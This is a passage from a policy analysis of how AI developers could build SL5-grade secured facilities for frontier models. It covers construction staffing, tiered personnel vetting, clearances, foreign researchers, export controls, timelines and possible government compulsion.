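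To start earlier, a developer would have to combine Paducah with Fort Bliss or private sites. The Army's target of 3 gigawatts by 2029 looks much too optimistic, because the project had no signed lease or settled power source in the spring of 2026. A developer that needs several gigawatts before 2030 will probably have to secure campuses that private companies are already building.

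## Who would build, run and work in the facility?

Builders, technicians, guards and AI researchers would all have to enter a secured facility, and each group would raise different problems. Builders would be the largest group, but most would leave before the facility held any AI models. Technicians and guards would stay for as long as the facility ran. Researchers would be the hardest to replace, and many are foreign citizens, who normally can't get a US security clearance.

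### Builders

Most people who build a SCIF in the United States don't need a security clearance. The government prefers US companies that employ US citizens, but permanent residents can also work on the project if the accrediting official approves extra precautions. Before work begins, the project needs a construction security plan, which sets out how guards will check identities, search people and vehicles, and protect the drawings. A site security manager makes sure everyone follows it.

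For SCIFs in more dangerous countries, the rules also require cleared American guards and surveillance technicians, who watch the construction workers and inspect materials. The builders of an American facility might want the same precautions if they expect a state attacker, since it is easiest to hide a device in a wall during construction.

When Meta announced its campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, in December 2024, it planned for about 5,000 construction workers at the peak and 500 permanent jobs. Meta later put the size at more than 2 gigawatts. At the same ratio of workers to power, the 720-megawatt middle case would need about 1,800 construction workers at the peak. If one surveillance technician could watch 20 of them, the site would need 90 technicians on every shift.

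Nobody seems to publish a count of electricians or pipefitters with clearances. Most SCIF builders don't need a clearance, so the general shortage of skilled tradespeople is probably a bigger problem than a shortage of cleared ones. Citizenship rules make the general shortage somewhat worse, because about a quarter of US construction workers were born abroad, though many of them are now citizens or permanent residents.

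Construction gets harder to staff once part of the campus is running. Paducah, for example, will open in stages between 2028 and 2032. A plumber connecting a new hall to the cooling system of a finished one may need to enter a working Red Zone, and the draft SL5 standard requires someone with the highest level of trust to escort the plumber the whole time. A developer can avoid much of this by giving each stage its own building and utilities.

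### What the draft standard asks of staff

The draft assigns every position one of five "sensitivity levels", from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how close the position is to the protected models and critical infrastructure. Each level includes the obligations of the level below it.

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A detailed background form, a standard non-disclosure agreement, periodic criminal record checks |
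| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with references, notice of travel, two-person approval of critical operations |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for custodians of the weights, intensive monitoring, restrictions after leaving the company |

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. At least one SenL-5 custodian must take part whenever two people approve an operation on the weights.

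Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendors, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the company must log what they do. The draft also requires two authorised people to be present at all times, which probably means that nobody may be in a Red Zone alone. Under a stricter reading, two people would have to be there day and night, which would take about ten employees to cover shifts, weekends and holidays.

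These rules are hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft. SenL-5 seems intended for the few people who look after the weights. But researchers' offices must be in Red Zones too, so a researcher at SenL-4 would need an escort to work at a computer. Suppose a company has 500 researchers and 450 are below SenL-5. Even if one escort could watch ten people, the company would need 45 escorts on every shift. It would be more practical to let SenL-4 researchers work unescorted in the offices and apply the strictest rule only around the weight enclaves.

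### Can a private company vet people well enough?

Thiergart and colleagues describe their five levels as the strongest feasible private version of government clearances, but leave open whether that is strong enough for SL5. Their background form imitates the SF-86, which applicants for government clearances fill in. A company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use, while government investigators can also search intelligence files. Federal law also bars most private employers from giving polygraph tests.

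State law may also limit vetting and monitoring. When a California employer hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate, the candidate can ask for a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all, because they don't want to give a suspected spy the counterintelligence assessment. The article suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. The SL5 draft also leaves open whether its monitoring would be feasible in California and Illinois.

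The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. It listed personnel vetting among the kinds of assistance they might give, but didn't specify what the vetting would involve or give companies a right to demand it. It also ordered a roadmap for high-security AI computing facilities to serve national security agencies.

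Nevo wants federal agencies to develop a screening process for AI staff, with exceptions to employment law if necessary, and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. The commission's rules require a power company to check a worker's employment, credit and criminal history and arrange a psychological assessment before letting them into sensitive parts of a plant unescorted. The FBI checks the worker's fingerprints. This process could be a good model for screening technicians at a private AI campus, because it uses some federal records without bringing every worker into a classified program.

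In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and he has pleaded not guilty. ABP Live's *Saudi National Arrested For Planting Recording Device At OpenAI San Francisco Office* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that he had improperly accessed model weights or source code. He is a Saudi citizen, but he had studied at MIT, worked at Meta and lived in the United States for more than a decade, so an ordinary background check might have found little to worry about.

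According to a court filing cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for an AI venture. The draft standard would require staff at SenL-3 and above to report such contact, but if the allegations are true, he had good reason not to. Monitoring might have worked better, since prosecutors say he used a company tool to look up executives' schedules and meeting rooms.

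### How long a government clearance takes

A company can't get security clearances for its staff on its own. RAND explains that an applicant must need access to classified information for official duties and have a federal agency as sponsor. A developer would therefore first need a classified contract that covered its research.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) investigates most clearance applicants. In late 2024, a typical Secret clearance took four to five months and a Top Secret clearance about eight, according to the agency's official figures. Waits may have changed considerably since then. The agency had a backlog of around 290,000 cases, which it cut by roughly a quarter during 2025. The Energy Department's Q clearance, which gives access to nuclear weapons secrets, requires the same investigation as Top Secret and so should take about as long, though the department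 itself decides whether to grant it.

In April 2026, DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) ended periodic reinvestigations of cleared contractors, which could save investigators some work. Contractors must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years.

Eight months is short compared with the time it takes to build a campus, so a developer can have its first staff ready if it starts early enough. Later hires are a bigger problem, because a researcher who joins after the facility opens might wait most of a year to start, by which time the company could be using a much better model. The draft standard allows provisional access while private vetting is under way, with extra controls to offset the risk.

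### Technicians, guards and a day's repairs

Modern data centers employ few people for their size. Meta's figures for Louisiana imply about one permanent job for every 4 megawatts, which would mean 180 people in the middle case and 14 in the small one. Fourteen is too few to run a site around the clock, because keeping a single post filled at all hours takes about five employees. A secured site also needs guards, alarm monitors and escorts, and ten such posts would require about 50 people. The smallest facility might therefore have several times as many security staff as technicians.

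Experienced security staff are already scarce. A former Secret Service agent told The Straits Times (*Help wanted*) that AI firms had "snapped up a lot of security talent" and that demand exceeded supply. Most salaries in the field range from $200,000 to $500,000. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also hired from the CIA. If AI companies keep recruiting from the intelligence agencies, the agencies could have fewer experts to help with vetting.

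Technicians might have to enter a secured hall of 100,000 GPUs about 18 times a day, based on figures in Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, or nearly eight a day. At the same rate per GPU, 100,000 GPUs would have about 47 a day. Meta attributed about 78% of its interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, which would be about 37 a day. Restarting a machine fixes some of these, so the estimate assumes that half need a visit.

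Suppose each visit takes two hours and an outside technician needs two SenL-5 employees in the room. The escorts would spend 72 hours a day on visits, which is nine eight-hour shifts, and covering those shifts seven days a week would take about 13 people. The middle case, with four times as many accelerators, would need about 50 escorts, and the large case about 250. Technicians with SenL-5 clearance wouldn't need escorts but would still have to work in pairs, so each visit would take two people instead of three.

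Meta's figures come from an older training cluster, where one failure could stop the whole job. Failures disrupt inference much less, because software can send an agent's requests to another copy of the model and leave the broken server for later. If 18 servers with eight GPUs each failed every day and technicians came once a week, about 1,000 of the 100,000 GPUs would be out of service just before each visit. Having up to 1% of the GPUs out of service is worth it to limit outside technicians' access to one day a week instead of seven.

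Experiments that train models can't continue through a failure in the same way, but they can restart from a saved checkpoint on spare machines. Meta's engineers had to do significant manual work only three times in the 54 days. Repairs may be more disruptive on newer hardware, because Nvidia now connects 72 chips in a single rack and one repair can take more of them offline. Based on these figures, a developer should still be able to staff the repairs, as long as it buys enough spare machines and vets the technicians early.

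### Foreign researchers

No leading AI company publishes the share of its researchers who are not US citizens. Infobae's *El arresto de un ingeniero de OpenAI reavivó temores sobre la contratación* (2026) reports that Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, estimated that a significant number of the company's employees were not US citizens, including some Chinese citizens. She also said that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American.

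Just Security reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Many of them will have become citizens. Applications for H-1B work visas show that the companies are still hiring abroad. Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAI are filing for more H-1B visas* (2026) reports that Anthropic's certified applications rose from 10 in the second quarter of 2025 to 59 a year later, and OpenAI's from 20 to 63. But these are new applications, so they don't show how many foreigners already work at the companies.

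A rule that admitted only citizens could therefore exclude a large part of the research staff. Such a rule is more or less the default on the government's own machines and in classified clouds, because clearances normally require citizenship. A private campus could vet foreigners itself, though Thiergart and colleagues haven't worked out what screening would count as equivalent.

Export law can also keep foreign researchers away from a model, even in an ordinary office. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Companies in other industries use a technology control plan, which sets out who may see what. The company must apply separately for each employee who needs a licence, and keep that person away from the controlled work until the government decides. Exceptions are available for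 nationals of some partner countries, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further and required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person, anywhere in the world, use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone, and its foreign staff lost access too. Two weeks later, the department sent a second letter exempting those employees and certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30.

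The legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt to its model and gets a reply. A developer that depends on foreign researchers still has to plan for the possibility that the government will do it again.

Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. Export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens, so a ban on "foreign persons" wouldn't have covered the engineer arrested at OpenAI, who had a green card. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) says that fears of theft by Chinese nationals are "not unfounded", but its example is an outside hacker who broke into OpenAI's messaging system in 2023. Just Security recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct, and most thoroughly checking the few who could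 move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards.

### Would researchers leave?

Many researchers would dislike working in a SCIF. They would have to leave their phones outside, report their foreign friends and travel plans, and perhaps stop publishing. The best could easily find other jobs. Just Security warns that restricting foreign researchers would drive them abroad, and that China is actively recruiting. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says in The Indian Express that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense. If he's right, a company that lost even a few important people to a less secure rival might relax its rules.

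However, some OpenAI employees wanted more security. Five people familiar with the matter told The Indian Express that staff had warned managers for years that foreign governments could easily obtain the company's secrets. In August, OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security. There seem to have been no reports of mass resignations over the change, but tighter controls on an office network are much milder than working in a windowless building without phones.

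Supporters of a government project can also point to Los Alamos, where leading physicists accepted censorship and isolation. But they were at war with Nazi Germany, and many believed the Germans were ahead in building an atomic bomb. Today's weapons laboratories may be a better comparison. They employ thousands of scientists with Q clearances, but those scientists all knew about the restrictions when they took the job. An AI company would be imposing restrictions on people who had joined under very different conditions.

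Researchers are less likely to leave over strict rules if all the leading companies adopt the same ones, since they would have fewer attractive places to go. The risk of departures is a good reason to set common standards and to apply the strictest rules to as few people as possible. Nobody seems to have surveyed frontier researchers about which conditions they would accept, so predictions of a mass departure are mostly guesswork.

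Researchers might also stay but avoid the secured facility. People tend to choose whichever tool is less trouble, which may partly explain the shift to other models after OpenAI tightened security around Astra.

### Does automation solve the problem?

If agents did nearly all the research, few researchers would need access to the facility. A developer that needed 50 people instead of 1,000 could vet each of them thoroughly, and would have less trouble finding enough people willing to work there.

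But this works only if the agents rarely need help. Suppose the facility in the middle case runs 100,000 agents, and each produces one result a day that takes a person five minutes to review. The reviews would take about 8,300 hours a day, the work of more than 1,000 people. If only one result in a hundred needed review, about ten reviewers would be enough. OpenAI's agents still often need help with longer tasks, so the higher figure is closer to present conditions.

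Automation also does little to reduce the other jobs. Technicians still have to repair broken servers, guards have to respond to alarms, and somebody has to check code before it enters a weight enclave. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, argues that a secure AI program needs vetted professionals to develop, test and monitor it. The site has an interest in saying so, but it is right about monitoring, because people also have to watch the agents.

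The remaining reviewers would also be unusually attractive targets for foreign intelligence, because they would see the agents' best ideas every day and could remember them after leaving the facility. With only ten reviewers, each would see a large share of those ideas, so a spy service might need to recruit only one.

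## How soon could each route deliver a working fleet?

If someone decided in January 2027 to build a secured facility, it could probably meet the small demand case by early 2029, the middle case by early 2030 and the large case by mid-2031. An existing government machine might host a small fleet by the end of 2027, but with much weaker protection. These dates are rough estimates based on past projects, and nobody has announced a facility on this timetable. They are also optimistic, because they assume nothing important goes wrong.

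### How long past projects took

| Project | Power | Work began | Work finished | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA data center, Utah | 65 MW | January 2011 | May 2014 | 40 months |
| Power and cooling upgrade, Livermore | 40 MW added | June 2020 | May 2022 | 23 months |
| El Capitan, from first delivery to classified use | About 35 MW | March 2024 | March 2025 | 12 months |
| Microsoft's Top Secret cloud, accreditation only | Undisclosed | December 2020 or earlier | August 2021 | At least 8 months |
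| Colossus, first phase, Memphis | About 150 MW | 2024 | 2024 | Just over 4 months |

In May 2010, the NSA hired a state authority to supply utilities to its Utah site under a separate contract from the building, so the two jobs could overlap. According to ENR's *Construction of National Cyber Security Center Gets Under Way in Utah*, the building contract followed that summer, with completion planned for October 2013.

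Then, between August 2012 and September 2013, the electrical system had ten arc faults, in which current jumps between conductors with an explosive flash. Route Fifty's *Meltdowns zap NSA's giant new data center* (2013), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says that each caused up to $100,000 in damage and that investigators needed six months to explain the first two. An Army Corps of Engineers team blamed fast-tracked construction and shortcuts around normal quality controls. The NSA told Congress that the press had exaggerated the damage, according to Dice's *NSA Denies Datacenter Disaster; Facility Opening On Time* (2013). Builders finished the center seven months late, so hurrying seems to have saved little or no time.

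**Livermore.** The upgrade for El Capitan went much better. It raised the computing center's electrical capacity from 45 to 85 megawatts, with new transmission lines and substations, and more than doubled the cooling, according to NNSA (2022). *The Road to El Capitan* (Auten and Epperly) reports that the laboratory finished on time and under its $100 million budget.

In 2022 the NNSA still expected the El Capitan computer to enter service in 2023, but *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) dates the delivery of its main hardware to March through May 2024. Most of the new power capacity was therefore in place about two years before the chips arrived. The laboratory accepted the machine in October 2024 and moved it to the classified environment in March 2025. In the meantime, users ran unclassified jobs, which probably made faults easier to fix because the manufacturer's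 engineers could work on the machine without classified data around.

Companies reveal little about how they build classified clouds, but Microsoft said in December 2020 that it had built the data centers for its Top Secret cloud and was working with the government on accreditation. The cloud opened in August 2021.

Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months. Berg and Ho note that 16 months would normally be very impressive for a similar project. The first phase had about 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, which would draw roughly 150 megawatts. But xAI started with an empty factory and brought in mobile gas turbines, so it didn't have to construct a building or wait for a full grid connection. It also didn't have to test shielding or satisfy a government official.

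The construction dates leave out much of the delay in government projects, since a federal agency may spend years winning approval and funding before construction begins. Another Livermore project, a digital infrastructure facility called DICE, began more than a decade before its completion, when laboratory leaders took a list of proposals to the NNSA, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NNSA, LLNL officials celebrate completion of critical lab digital infrastructure upgrade*.

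Lawsuits can add more years. Arnab Datta of the Institute for Progress argues that agencies spend so long on permits because they are trying to make decisions that will survive in court. *Compute in America* (Datta, 2025) gives the example of the Cardinal-Hickory transmission line, which entered the regulatory process in 2014 and got its first approvals in 2019 and 2020. Litigation then delayed its completion until 2024. A secured campus that needed a similar new line could miss every date in this section.

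### Steps that overlap and steps that don't

While architects design the building, the developer can prepare the site, order chips, arrange power, start vetting staff and write the software for the weight enclaves. Clearances take under a year, and chip orders for the small and middle cases are manageable, so neither should delay the opening if the developer starts early.

Construction has to follow a stricter order, so a late design change delays every later step. Designers need to know the security requirements before they can draw the shielding, and inspectors can't test the shielding until contractors have sealed the walls, floor and ceiling. The accrediting official then has to approve the computers as installed.

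The estimates below add up the durations of these consecutive steps for a private company that accredits its own facility. They assume the site's power is already arranged. In the middle case, the company splits the fleet among three 240-megawatt sites and builds them at the same time.

| Step | Small case | Middle case | Large case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and design | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
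| Construction and shielding | 12 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| Inspection and shielding tests | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| Installing and approving the computers | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| Total | 24 months | 36 months | 54 months |
| Opening, if work starts in January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 | July 2031 |

The twelve-month construction schedule for the small case is much shorter than Utah's, although the two facilities have about the same power. It is only slightly longer than the schedule for the ordinary 60-megawatt data center that Giga Energy is building in Texas, which leaves just a few months for the shielding. If the small case took as long to build as Utah did, it would open in mid-2031.

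The power assumption matters most for the large case. Berg and Ho cite an earlier Epoch report's estimate, based on past projects, that power plants above 3 gigawatts take around five years to build. A developer that ordered such a plant in January 2027 would get it around January 2032. The developer could meet the July 2031 date only by hardening campuses whose power supply is already under construction.

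Datta's target is slightly more ambitious. In May 2025 he hoped for secure 5-gigawatt clusters between 2028 and 2030 if the government sped up permits and energy projects. He also said that GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, was already sold out until 2030.

### A schedule for each route

The four routes add different delays to these steps.

| Route | Small case | Middle case | Large case | What changes the schedule |
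|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing government machines | End of 2027 | Too few chips | Too few chips | No construction, but an agreement and software changes |
| Accredited commercial clouds | Autumn 2028 in an existing hall, mid-2029 in a new one | Mid-2030 | Early 2032 | Government contract and accreditation |
| New campuses on federal land | Late 2029 | Late 2030 | 2032 or later | Final lease and environmental review |
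| Private campuses with government help | Early 2029 | Early 2030 | Mid-2031 | Nothing beyond the steps above |

**Existing government machines.** OpenAI announced its arrangement with the weapons laboratories in January 2025, and o3 was running on Venado by August. A similar installation on El Capitan might take about ten months, because the developer would have to adapt its software to AMD's chips. The small case would occupy about two thirds of the machine, so the government would have to pause much of its weapons work. The machine would also remain well short of SL5.

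**Accredited commercial clouds.** A cloud company with a finished classified hall and spare power could skip construction. If the contract took six months, installing accelerators six and accreditation eight, the hall would open in autumn 2028. The estimate for a new building adds six months for the contract and government accreditation. It is unclear whether any cloud company has 54 megawatts to spare in a classified hall.

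For **new campuses on federal land**, the estimate adds nine months for a final lease and the environmental review. This puts the middle case at October 2030, near the end of the period when Paducah's planned power should become sufficient. Fort Bliss might have 100 megawatts of ordinary computing by the end of 2027, but the design would already have to include the shielding.

Private campuses look fastest for new construction because the developer can start without waiting for a lease or a federal budget. But government help could take time if the company needed new legal authority to vet its staff.

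Nevo's plan for government-owned facilities would take longer because its stages follow one another: a feasibility study, a small pilot that only runs models, and then full-scale construction. If the study took one year, the pilot two and a medium-sized facility three, the facility would open in 2033. Officials could save perhaps 18 months by designing the full-scale site while the pilot was under construction, but they might have to change the design after seeing how the pilot performed.

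### The SL5 Task Force's two goals

Lisa Thiergart's task force wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. An earlier project page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gave a target of three to six months for activation.

The first goal has already slipped a little. Thiergart (*Security*, May 2025) wanted the option within three years, ideally less, and said the effort was "probably about three years late". She guessed that most frontier companies were then between SL2 and SL3.

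One small shielded building looks barely achievable by early 2029, but a middle-sized fleet would miss that deadline even on the optimistic schedule. Current chips also lack some of the protections the draft standard requires, so a building that opened on time might still not reach SL5.

For the second goal to hold, the company would need to have finished nearly everything slow before it made the decision:

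- a shielded building with power and cooling, on a site with room for the outer fences;
- accelerators with the right security features, which the company must request while the manufacturer is still designing the chips;
- a separate secured network for experiments, with a staging area for outside papers and code;
- enough thoroughly vetted staff to fill every shift and escort everyone else;
- tested and signed software that can run the company's current model inside an enclave.

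The six months would then be spent moving the weights, tightening access and monitoring, and checking that everything works. An outside official would have little time to accredit the site from scratch, since accrediting Microsoft's Top Secret cloud took at least eight months. The company's own security chief could approve the site faster, but that would give outsiders less assurance. It would be better to get government approval in advance and keep it current.

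Leaving a building full of accelerators idle would be extremely expensive. The company could use them for ordinary work under looser rules and apply the strict rules later, but someone would then have to inspect the hardware again. Applying the strict rules to a small part of the fleet from the start would avoid some of that reinspection and give the staff practice.

### When might automated research arrive?

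OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about ten months before a new secured building could hold the small case. The draft standard also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, who said AI might be one to two years from autonomously building its next generation. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that, on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI companies have reached their thresholds for automated research.

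Some independent forecasts give equally short timelines. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI systems take over nearly all AI research during 2027, although its authors have since moved their own central estimates later. In May 2025, Thiergart thought human-level AI might be less than two years away.

Others expect much slower progress. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the combined forecast of 2,778 AI researchers was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The survey is only weak evidence that automated research is far away, because outperforming people at every task is much harder than automating AI research, and the researchers answered before AI agents could do much useful work.

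The danger will also probably grow gradually, though the forecasts give the impression of a single arrival date. A model that doubles a company's pace of research is already worth stealing, even if people still choose the projects.

If the fast forecasts are right, the first automated researchers will run in buildings that exist today or are already under construction, and the important decisions will be which existing hall to use and how many agents to run there. If the slow forecasts are right, there is time to run a pilot and wait for better chips. The shielding would keep its value through a delay but the chips wouldn't, so a company unsure about timing could build the shielded shell early and order most of the chips later.

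### A partial move

A developer could save time by putting only its strongest model in secured space and leaving weaker models outside. With 10,000 accelerators, the secured part could run 10,000 to 100,000 agents on 18 megawatts of power. A new building of that size might open in late 2028. The secured part would be similar to the inference-only pilots that Nevo proposes.

In the strict version, the strongest model would plan the research, and weaker models on ordinary machines would write the code and run the experiments. The draft standard suggests a similar division of labour but keeps the weaker models and all experiments on the SL5 network. Dropping that requirement accounts for most of the time the shortcut saves.

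That would protect the strongest model's weights much better than it would protect the company's ideas. Thiergart notes that an algorithmic secret may be only a couple of lines of code. A spy who could watch the outside machines would see each new training method when the weaker models tested it. If the company's lead comes mainly from its methods, the spy might hardly need the weights.

If the company trains its strongest model in an ordinary data center, a thief can copy the weights before they reach the secured building. Nevo's pilots would have the same problem if they took in a finished model in an emergency. Moving the model would stop later thefts, but it wouldn't prove that nobody had already taken a copy.

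A partial move still seems worthwhile as a first step, especially if the strongest model improves so quickly that an old copy soon loses its value. It would be less useful if the weaker models outside were nearly as good at research. Researchers might then do most of their work with those models, as apparently happened when OpenAI tightened security around Astra, and the secured building would protect a model few people used.

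### Could the government force a move?

A president could try to order a company to move its models into a government site, but the legal basis would be doubtful without a new law from Congress. So far the White House has asked agencies to work with "willing" AI companies.

The Defense Production Act is the most obvious candidate. Its requisition powers have lapsed, but the president can still use it to allocate materials and services. Its definition of materials includes some technical information, which the government could argue covers model weights. But the Act mentions technical information only as an accessory to the use of goods. Reserving a company's services is also very different from ordering it to hand over its main product and continue its research elsewhere.

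The Military Selective Service Act, which governs the draft, gives the president a stronger power. It lets the president place compulsory orders for goods that Congress has authorised for the armed forces, and take possession of a plant whose owner refuses. A court would have to decide whether an AI model counts as such goods and a data center as such a plant. The power also covers only purchases that Congress has already approved, which probably excludes a company's private research program.

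The Supreme Court mentioned an earlier version of this law when it stopped President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952. The government admitted it hadn't met the law's conditions. The Court ruled less than two months after the seizure, so a company might stop a compulsory move in court before anyone had installed its software at the new site.

Compensation would be another problem. In 1984 the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. A court might have to value a frontier model and the business the company lost with it. The government also couldn't force researchers to keep working for the project.

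The government can also apply pressure less directly. It can use export controls to restrict who may use a model, as Anthropic found in June 2026, or offer contracts and faster access to electricity in exchange for better security. Thiergart and Datta both suggest tying energy help to a company's level of security. Companies would have less reason to fight such an arrangement in court.

Even an undisputed order would save little time. A courier can deliver the weights in a day, but most of the schedule is for building somewhere to run the agents. A compulsory move before 2029 would therefore put the model on a machine like El Capitan, in a classified cloud with whatever chips it had, or in the company's own data center with federal guards outside. The legal power would be more useful later, if secured buildings were ready and a company refused to use them.

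### When demand outgrows the site

An AI site might lack the power and cooling for the next generation of machines by the time it opens. Livermore's computing center, which dates from 2004, had this problem by 2020, according to AFCEA, an association for defence electronics.

The middle case is based on the compute that a leading developer used for research at the end of 2025, about 400,000 H100 equivalents. If the developer's needs doubled each year, which is much slower than OpenAI's recent growth, it would need 6.4 million by the end of 2029. A facility that opened then with the originally planned chips would have about 6% of that amount.

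If chip efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, new accelerators at the end of 2029 will use roughly 290 watts per H100 equivalent. The same 720 megawatts could then run about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, nearly 40% of the fleet. The middle case would need only about 115 megawatts, so a developer satisfied with that much compute could probably have it some months before January 2030.

It is therefore safer to size a secured site by its power and cooling than by a number of chips, and to order the chips as late as possible. The racks must also be able to handle hardware that draws far more power per square foot, because an underpowered shielded hall would be very hard to upgrade without breaking the shielding.

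According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Managing for the Future* (2020), the laboratory intended its expansion to serve two exascale computers over a decade, starting with El Capitan. It can therefore install the next machine while El Capitan is still running. An AI company that replaced its accelerators every few years would need similar spare capacity, perhaps a shielded hall that stood empty at first. Otherwise, it would have to shut down part of its research each time new chips arrived.
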